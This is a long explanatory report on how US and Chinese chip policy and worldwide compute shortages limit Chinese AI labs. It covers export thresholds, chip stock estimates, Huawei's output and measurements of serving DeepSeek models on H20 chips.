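# How Compute Scarcity Shapes the AI Capabilities That Constrained Labs Serve and Ration

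## Export controls, AI chips and what it takes to run a model

Large language models run on specialised processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The number of these chips a company has limits both what it can build and how many people it can serve. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. Chinese developers have still released models that come close to the strongest American ones. But since early 2026 demand from their customers has exceeded what their chips can serve, mainly because of AI agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a long task. The export controls account for only part of this shortage, because AI chips are scarce worldwide.

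Compute is processing capacity, meaning the chips and the hours they run. A constrained lab is a developer, in practice nearly always Chinese, that cannot freely buy the most advanced chips because of export controls.

A lab uses compute to train models and to serve them. Training runs huge amounts of text through a model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it writes. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests, and each request takes additional compute. Many chips can do either job, so a lab that gains many users may have fewer chips left to train its next model.

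### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a tenant pastes a 750-word letter from a landlord into a chatbot and asks for the deadline to reply. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units providers use to measure and bill model use. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the letter is roughly 1,000 tokens.

Suppose also that the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token. (Many large models have far more parameters but use only a small part of them at a time, a design called mixture of experts.) Each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes about 80 billion operations and the whole letter about 80 trillion. This first stage, reading the prompt, is called prefill. Because the whole letter is available from the start, the chip can process all 1,000 tokens in parallel, so the speed of prefill depends mostly on how much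 arithmetic the chip can do per second.

During prefill, the chip computes two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for each token at each layer of the network. The model uses them to weigh every earlier token in the conversation when it chooses the next one, so the chip stores them in a KV cache rather than recomputing them each time. The cache takes tens to hundreds of kilobytes per token, depending on the model's design. That is a few hundred megabytes at most for the landlord's letter, but it can be tens of gigabytes for an agent that has worked through 100,000 tokens of files and error messages. All of it should stay in the chip's fast memory while the model writes.

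The model then writes its answer, a stage called decode. It produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch all 40 billion parameters from memory again. If each parameter takes one byte, that is 40 gigabytes per token. A chip's memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move from its memory to its arithmetic units. At 4,000 gigabytes per second, each token takes 10 milliseconds, and a 100-token answer takes one second. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second finishes the arithmetic for one token in about a quarter of a millisecond, so its arithmetic units are idle 97 percent of the time.

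Providers fill the idle time by batching. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to write the next token of many different answers. Each answer needs its own KV cache, so the size of the memory limits how many answers fit in a batch, and long conversations lower that limit.

These are ceilings, since real chips fall short of their peak figures, and the largest models do not fit on one chip. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips. Chips that share a model must pass intermediate results to one another, so the speed of the links between them also matters.

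Serving thus depends on arithmetic speed for prefill, memory bandwidth for decode, memory size for the KV cache and chip-to-chip links for large models. The export rules have not limited all of these equally, and the chips Nvidia designed for China reflect that.

### What the rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, summarise the test: the rule caught a chip only if it crossed two lines at once. The first was 600 gigabytes per second of traffic in and out of the chip. The second was a score of 4,800 for total processing performance, or TPP:

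TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The H200 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. TPP measures only peak arithmetic speed, so a chip with slow memory can have the same score as one with fast memory.

The controls covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to stay below only one of them. It sold China the A800 and H800, near copies of its A100 and H100 with slower links to other chips. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, closed this route and ended sales of both chips to China.

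The later thresholds, which Del Sozzo and colleagues list from the January 2025 version of the rules, no longer depend on links between chips. They control any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density is high enough. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, and limiting it stops a manufacturer from selling several small, dense chips in place of one large one. A lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,370.

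The table sets the chips side by side, using Nvidia's peak specifications. Bandwidth is in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth | Sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 900 | none after October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 400 | open until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | 900 | licence needed from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 | case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
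| B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | none |

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the best chip of 2025, the B300, has 23.6 times the performance of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200, measured by TPP. Per dollar, its advantage is smaller, at 5.16 times over the H20 and 2.57 times over the H200. They stress that they compare theoretical peaks and did not test real workloads. Their data also stop at 2025, so they don't capture how each newer generation of Nvidia chips widens the gap.

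How much the gap matters depends on the stage of serving. For the landlord's letter, the H20, the chip that the rules weakened most, would need about 0.27 seconds for the prefill at peak speed, nearly seven times as long as the H200's 0.04. Generating the 100-token answer would take 1 second on the H20 and about 0.83 on the H200. Measured speeds don't match these figures exactly, but the difference between the two stages is real, and it comes up in almost every decision a constrained lab makes about serving.

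### Licences granted, chips withheld

The rules changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, which the Trump administration said in May it would not enforce. Washington halted exports of the H20 in April and reversed the decision about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, but sales did not recover. Fortune reported in *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) that Nvidia said in November its data-centre chip sales to China had been essentially nil in the previous quarter.

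In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the far stronger H200, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January. For chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials would now review applications for sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the earlier thresholds did not account for memory bandwidth.

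The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. So even under the relaxed policy, Chinese supply depends on how many chips are left over after American orders.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship, according to congressional committee figures reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000.

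Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, according to a US commerce official. The first H200s arrived at ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, noted that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

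On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips to China, after selling 2.4 billion dollars' worth there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Hopper generation includes the H200 and the H20, so Nvidia was selling China neither going into December. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report that carries Kress's remarks, adds that Beijing has restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

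American export controls are only part of the reason for the shortage. Washington bans the export of the B300 and other top chips to China, but it has been willing to license the H200. If a Chinese lab cannot get an H200 in December 2026, that is largely because of Beijing.

Chinese companies have also used advanced chips outside China by renting time in foreign data centres. Sales of these chips to companies headquartered in China already needed a licence wherever the chips were going, as May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms. Renting was less restricted until 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues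 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s or a little over 200 B300s, a small cluster for a large AI company. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

### The labs, and how close they are

Most of what follows concerns seven Chinese developers. Four are specialist AI companies. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, became known abroad for training strong models cheaply, reportedly on a few thousand H800s. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) makes the GLM series, and MiniMax sells models under its own name. The other three are large internet companies with several businesses besides AI, including renting out computing power. They are Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat. The specialists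 have often published their best models as open weights, so anyone with enough chips can download and run them.

A frontier-adjacent model is some months behind the strongest public models but close enough to do much of the same work. The size of the gap depends on the task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart made one of the more careful comparisons, testing the hacking ability of Kimi K3 and the leading closed models, which users can reach only through their developers. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break through, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times in ten. The gap was wider on a harder test, which involved turning 41 recent flaws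 in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a similar simulated attack, but that none had finished it. If the two exercises are comparable, the leading open-weight model in July was roughly where the best public models had been at the start of the year. This comparison covers only one skill. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards to see their full ability, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer would have got from them. Developers on both sides have since released stronger models.

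## Where the shortage comes from

Chinese labs began rationing their services in early 2026, more than three years after the first American chip controls took effect. The delay suggests that the controls were not the only cause. The new factor was demand, which rose over the winter as customers began using agents.

### What agents did to demand

Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (21 April 2026) described outages, price rises and usage limits at most large Chinese developers, and linked them mainly to coding assistants. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, said that agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on users' own computers, need tens or even hundreds of times more tokens per task.

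A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose an ordinary chat exchange takes 2,000 tokens, and an agent fixing a bug calls the model 20 times. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent resends the whole history each time. If that history starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with every call, the 20 calls total 230,000 tokens, 115 times as many as the chat. Providers can reuse the KV cache for the repeated part, so compute rises less than the token count. Zhang had a reason to stress the burden, because Zhang's company had been raising its prices, but the range is about right.

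Total usage also rose quickly. Traffic through OpenAI's API grew from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion at the end of March 2026. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, weekly usage in April was seven to eight times the level a year earlier, according to CITIC Securities figures cited by Caixin. Chinese models drove much of that growth, but not all of that usage was on Chinese chips, because companies elsewhere also run open-weight Chinese models on their own hardware.

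### Rationing where there are no export limits

Anthropic and OpenAI can buy any chip Nvidia makes, if Nvidia has one to sell, and both ran short of compute in the same months in spring. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that Anthropic's API was available 98.95 percent of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, which amounts to nearly 23 hours of downtime. Established cloud companies aim for 99.99 percent, or about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. David Hsu, who founded the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

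OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding and business products. The app was to go offline on 26 April and the API in September. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said she spent much of her working day looking for compute that would be available soon. GitHub put new caps on its Copilot coding assistant, and OpenAI began charging business customers of its coding agent by the token. On 4 April Anthropic announced that its flat-fee subscriptions would no longer cover outside tools such as OpenClaw. Caixin reports that these tools used so many tokens that the subscriptions lost money.

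The price of renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, also rose 48 percent, from $2.75 an hour in February to $4.08 in April. CoreWeave, a large American chip-rental company, had already raised its prices by more than 20 percent and now wanted three-year contracts from smaller customers. Bank of America's analysts expected demand to exceed supply until at least 2029. The underlying constraint is production at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google. Its new 3-nanometre plants do not start production until 2027 or 2028.

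Chinese labs would almost certainly have rationed something in 2026 even without export controls. American companies faced the same shortage for the same reason and adopted many of the same remedies. The controls can't explain why rationing exists or why it began when it did.

Export controls may still explain how bad the shortage is. Anthropic ran short partly because its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April, and few companies could have added chips that fast. It could at least spend the money on chips, whereas a Chinese lab with the same revenue could not have legally bought a B300 at any price. But lifting the controls would not have produced any extra wafers in Taiwan, so much of what Chinese buyers gained would have come out of other customers' orders.

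### How much compute China has

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article by Aqib Zakaria in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counts the chips that Chinese companies have obtained through each channel. It measures them in H100-equivalents, with each chip's value equal to its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
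| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Chinese companies together could reach about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Zakaria takes as the world's stock. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If both figures are right, those five had about five times as much as all Chinese companies could reach.

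The figures in the legal row come from company filings and are fairly reliable. Those in the smuggled and rented rows come from simulations that draw at random from guessed ranges, so new evidence can change them considerably. After prosecutors alleged that executives of the server maker Supermicro had plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, Zakaria's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

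Other evidence supports the estimate that about 1.8 million H100-equivalents of the total are in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It puts the median at roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total near 2 million. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do.

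A companion piece for ChinaTalk by Nick Corvino estimated China's chip stock from the AI work the country does and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the total depends on an assumed utilization rate. Corvino added up the work, from chatbots to surveillance cameras, and concluded that it requires at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. He then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are busy at any moment. At 10 percent the answer would have been 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million.

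The 20 percent figure is also odd because it implies that four-fifths of the chips are idle while labs turn customers away. Part of the reason is probably that the idle chips belong to other organisations. Corvino's allowance covers machines in transit, clusters still being set up and training hardware between runs, and many Chinese chips sit in universities and local government computing centres that don't serve chatbots. Corvino also based the estimate on a level of use that was rising fast. If serving grew fivefold in 2026, the same method would put the need at about 11 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

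Counting chips in H100-equivalents considerably understates China's capacity to generate answers. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters most for decode, they would count as nearly 1.8 million H100s. The count does not similarly understate China's capacity to read long prompts, which is a problem for these labs because agents send very long prompts.

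### Huawei's output

Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 of 2025. Those chips would be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By this measure, Huawei's output would be under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the end of Epoch's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

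The scarce part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch bases its estimate of 1.5 million chips on how much memory Huawei can get from each source. Around 430,000 are 910Cs, last year's model, which use up stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025. Another 320,000 are the new 950DT, mostly with Chinese-made HBM. The remaining 750,000 are the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Its bandwidth is 1,600 gigabytes per second, well under half the H20's, so it suits prefill far better than decode. Epoch's 910C estimate is below the 600,000 that Huawei planned for the year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

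Making the processors is also slow. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei depends on, gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from raw wafer to finished chip, compared with about three for similar work at TSMC. Huawei filled the gap for a while with parts from abroad. According to The Decoder, the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip, by getting around export controls.

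US export controls are much of the reason China's domestic chip industry is not ready yet. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, which is why SMIC cannot match TSMC's density, and since late 2024 it has also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch expects that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output would stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. The controls on tools and memory limit supply at least as much as the controls on finished chips, which get most of the attention.

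### The chips Beijing keeps out

Beijing's part in the shortage is easier to measure because the chips are sitting in a warehouse. Installing the roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about a third to Zakaria's estimate of the compute inside China. These chips equal roughly two-thirds of Huawei's production for the year.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price. The card is a weaker Nvidia product that the export rules allow. In July, officials had told companies that they could get permission for a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to put Chinese processors first for inference. Beijing's pressure therefore falls hardest on serving,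 where the labs are short of compute.

Beijing also wants to create demand for its own chip industry, according to Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A shortage serves that goal by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. The policy is also a reaction to the controls, and Beijing probably wouldn't have turned the H200 away if Washington had never cut off the H100.

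The hold on H200s can't account for the rationing in spring, however, because the US Commerce Department was still approving licences in May and new chips take months to install. The hold matters more for the second half of the year. Demand may be growing severalfold a year, and at that rate 600,000 chips would have eased the labs' shortage for some months.

### Rented abroad, or diverted

Chinese companies got more than half of the compute in Zakaria's estimate through smuggling or overseas rental. Smuggling is illegal under American law, but renting was usually legal until the November 2026 rule.

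Rental is the largest and least certain row in the table. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster that Oracle built for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor. Labs can probably use this pool for large training runs, though Zakaria doubts it because of the delay in sending data back and forth. Training needs very fast links between the chips, but the chips are all in the same building, so a delay of some milliseconds to Beijing makes little difference. China's limits on sending its users' data abroad, which a comment under the article mentions, are a likelier obstacle and would also make it awkward to serve Chinese customers from Johor.

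ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the new rule requires overseas data centres to identify the companies that use them. The rule also requires more licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rules to cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. Some of that revenue would have come from customers with no Chinese tenants, but the figure suggests that Chinese companies' renting of overseas computing power was growing fast.

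The best-known case of suspected smuggling is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese clients. American authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went through its territory to Malaysia. Megaspeed has denied diverting chips illegally.

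China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Countries' trade records often disagree for other reasons, so the gap suggests smuggling but doesn't reliably measure it.

*Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company filings that found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia processors. The sum includes buildings and projects that may never get their chips. Even if all of it had been spent on H200 servers at 2025 prices, around 2 million yuan for eight chips, it would have bought about 92,000 chips, some 3 percent of Zakaria's total. The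 review shows open demand for restricted chips across China, from universities and remote provinces as well as large companies, but it doesn't show how many chips got past the restrictions.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot had access to GB300s, Nvidia systems that combine the company's banned B300 chips with its central processors. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* repeats the allegation without evidence or a reply from Moonshot. Even if the allegation is true, the machines could have been in China, which would mean somebody had broken the export rules, or in a rented data centre abroad. Technopolis News states that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on chips of this type. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, thinks the training may have happened outside China.

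### Do the controls bind?

Evidence of leaks clearly shows that China can still get some advanced chips. IDC, a market research firm, estimated that Nvidia made up 34 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in the first half of 2026, when Nvidia described itself as effectively shut out of the country. The two statements aren't directly comparable, and some of those chips may have been older stock or permitted models, but a third of shipments is still a large share for a company in that position.

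But prices on China's unofficial market show that smuggling and rental do not supply Chinese labs freely. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times the price a year before. That is around $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Epoch AI estimates that a B300, which has three and a half times the H200's arithmetic speed, costs roughly $40,000 on the open market. Beijing's import policy and the worldwide scarcity that pushed up Blackwell rents must both contribute to the premium.

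Leaders of Chinese AI labs have blamed chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs could devote enormous compute to next-generation research, while Chinese labs used most of their compute to meet customer demand. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening. Because Liang spoke well before the agent boom, his remark is evidence that export controls were already holding DeepSeek back when demand was modest.

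DeepSeek's behaviour since then is consistent with a shortage of compute. On 30 September 2026 it released versions of several of its core software libraries for Huawei chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain this as an exchange in which Huawei needs a leading lab to prove its hardware and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect the lab to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. Rewriting low-level software for a weaker chip is expensive, and a company with a free choice of hardware would have little reason to do it, though Shan and Patel note that DeepSeek also faces pressure from within China to use Huawei chips.

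If Chinese companies could buy a tenth of what Nvidia will make in 2026, they would receive 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times Huawei's output and not far short of everything Zakaria estimates they have now. No documented leak comes close to that in one year. The controls, including those on memory and chipmaking tools, are probably the largest single reason Chinese labs have so little compute, and the rush to agents is why they had to start rationing it.

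Both cases can be right because training and serving need chips in different ways. DeepSeek reported that the main training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, or about two months on 2,000 chips. Later models need far more, but a lab can still rent a cluster in Johor or buy one through an intermediary, and it needs the cluster only until the run ends. Serving millions of customers takes many more chips, all day and for as long as the customers stay. The leaks supply enough chips for a few labs to train models close to the frontier, but not enough to serve those models to everyone who asks.

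Rented compute, more than a third of the total supply if Zakaria's estimate is right, is now the most exposed part because the November rule covers the largest foreign data centres.

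## How many tokens a fixed stock of chips can serve

Memory largely determines how many customers a lab can serve with the chips it has. In August 2026, engineers working on SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, ran DeepSeek's largest model on H20s and produced the most detailed public measurements of this limit on a chip made for China. The research organisation LMSYS published the results in *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, which lists contributors from the Chinese payments company Ant Group.

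### Weights and conversations compete for memory

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each machine, or node, in the tests had eight H20s with fast links between them. The decode nodes used an H20 variant with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of the usual 96, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes per node.

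At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes 1,600 gigabytes and does not fit on a node. The team stored most of the parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, which cuts the total to a little over 800 gigabytes. The KV caches use the memory left after the parameters and the software's working space.

Caches get only the memory that the weights leave free, so shrinking the weights can multiply the space for caches. When the team spread the model over two nodes for fast replies, 8-bit weights left each chip room to cache 1.09 million tokens. With 4-bit weights, each chip had room for 4.87 million, and a more compact cache format raised this to 11 million. LMSYS treats these figures as upper limits, and the server may accept fewer tokens in practice.

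By the same arithmetic, a single node can hold only one request with a million-token context. With 4-bit weights on one node, each chip holds about 100 gigabytes of weights, roughly the same as with 8-bit weights on two nodes, where the cache had room for 1.09 million tokens. But on one node each chip must cache every layer of the model instead of half of them, which halves the room to about 540,000 tokens. The compact cache format multiplies that by 2.27, to about 1.2 million.

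Part of the problem is that the eight chips can't divide the cache between them. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* explains that software can't split most of V4's attention, the part of the network that uses the cache, in the usual way. Each chip in the fast layout therefore seems to keep its own copy of the conversation. For high output, the team used a different layout, in which each chip handles its own users and the chips share only the weights of the experts, the blocks of parameters that a mixture-of-experts model chooses among for each token. Spread over four nodes, this layout holds four requests of a million tokens each per chip, or 32 per node. It holds eight per chip at 512,000 tokens and 16 at 256,000, so each doubling of the context halves the number of requests.

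When the caches fill the memory, the server can't accept another request until one finishes. *HiSparse* (2026) measured the resulting queue on V4-Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. The average wait for the first token was 26 seconds with 8 simultaneous requests and 829 seconds with 64, although the requests already running had not slowed down much. Moving the unused parts of the cache to the computer's ordinary memory cut that wait to 171 seconds and roughly doubled output, so software can ease the memory limit.

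### Speed for each user against total output

Because batching spreads the cost of fetching the weights, output depends heavily on how many requests fit on a chip. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RoofLang*, write the memory traffic for each token that a server generates as

traffic per token = (P + B × K) / B = P/B + K

where P is the size of the weights, B is the number of requests in the batch and K is the amount of cache that one request reads per token. A larger batch shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The formula assumes that every step reads all the weights, which is about right for a large batch because its requests between them use nearly every expert.

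On four nodes, 32 requests per chip make a batch of 1,024, so each token's share of the 800 gigabytes of weights is about 0.8 gigabytes. With four requests per chip, the share is 6.3 gigabytes. The table shows how batch size affected LMSYS's results with the four-node layout. "4K" means a context of about 4,000 tokens.

| Context | Requests per chip | Output tokens per second, per chip | Output tokens per second, per user |
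| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4K | 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 4K | 4 | 236 | 59 |
| 4K | 16 | 564 | 35 |
| 4K | 32 | 703 | 22 |
| 1M | 1 | 67 | 67 |
| 1M | 4 | 177 | 44 |

A chip serving 32 conversations with 4K-token contexts produces 703 tokens a second, and a chip serving four conversations with million-token contexts produces 177. Each long-context token therefore takes about four times as much chip time to decode. Most of the difference comes from the smaller batch. Reducing the batch from 32 short conversations to four lowers output from 703 to 236 tokens a second, and lengthening those four contexts from 4K to 1M tokens lowers it further to 177.

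The four long-context users do get faster answers, at 44 tokens a second each instead of 22. A chip serving short conversations at a similar speed would produce roughly 490 tokens a second in total, so the gap at equal speed is nearer three to one. But the provider can't slow the long conversations down to increase total output, because a fifth request doesn't fit on the chip.

With 16 short requests per chip in a two-node layout, each chip produced 584 tokens a second, or about 4,670 for an eight-chip node. At that rate, a node could write about 403 million tokens a day while serving 128 conversations at once, each at about 36 tokens a second. This estimate assumes short prompts and a full queue all day, and it excludes the chips that read the prompts.

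Fast replies use much more chip capacity than slow ones. When LMSYS gave a whole H20 node to one user, the best speed was 271 tokens a second, or 34 per chip, about a twentieth of the 703 that a chip reaches when it is full. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* shows the same trade-off on newer hardware. On coding-agent traffic, each B300 handled 87,616 tokens a second when users got 30 tokens a second each, and 4,418 when they got 200. These totals include prompt tokens, so they are not comparable with the H20 figures, but the ratio is again about 20 to one. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) calculates that serving an older DeepSeek model on eight H100s costs about $21 per million tokens with sixteen users at 17 tokens a second each, and $9.41 with a hundred users at 6. Few people would put up with 6 tokens a second, which is slower than they read.

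All these figures depend on software. LMSYS's first configuration reached 320 tokens a second per chip with 32 short requests and 27 at a context of one million tokens. By the end of the work, the same chips reached 703 and 177. These software changes raised decode throughput more than doubling the number of chips would have, and they required no export licence. The quality check was limited, though. The 4-bit configuration got 95.5 percent of 1,000 school-level maths problems right, just above the team's pass mark of 95.

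V4-Pro also needs unusually little memory to serve at long context, because DeepSeek designed it to keep a small KV cache. Models with larger caches reach the memory limit sooner.

### Reading and writing on separate machines

The 403 million figure covers only decode. Large providers now usually run prefill on separate machines because the two stages strain different parts of a chip. A prefill machine also needs less memory, since it can drop each conversation's cache after sending it to a decode machine. LMSYS therefore used 96-gigabyte H20s for prefill and kept the 141-gigabyte ones for decode. Separating the stages also keeps a long prompt from delaying other users' answers on the same chip.

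Some chips are much better at prefill than decode, or the reverse. *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five unnamed accelerators with an eight-chip H100 system on agent traffic. One reached 81 percent of the H100 system's speed in prefill and 210 percent in decode. Another reached 25 percent in prefill and 3.5 percent in decode. A lab that takes whatever hardware it can get can assign each kind of chip to the stage it handles better.

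The drawback is that the prefill machine must send each KV cache to a decode machine. Wang and colleagues calculate that 80 requests a second with contexts of 64,000 tokens would produce about 23 gigabytes of V4-Pro cache a second, more than ordinary long-distance links carry. Less data has to travel when agents resend history that the system has already cached. In the traffic Wang and colleagues studied, the system had already cached about 90 percent of the average prompt, so it only had to send the cache for the new part.

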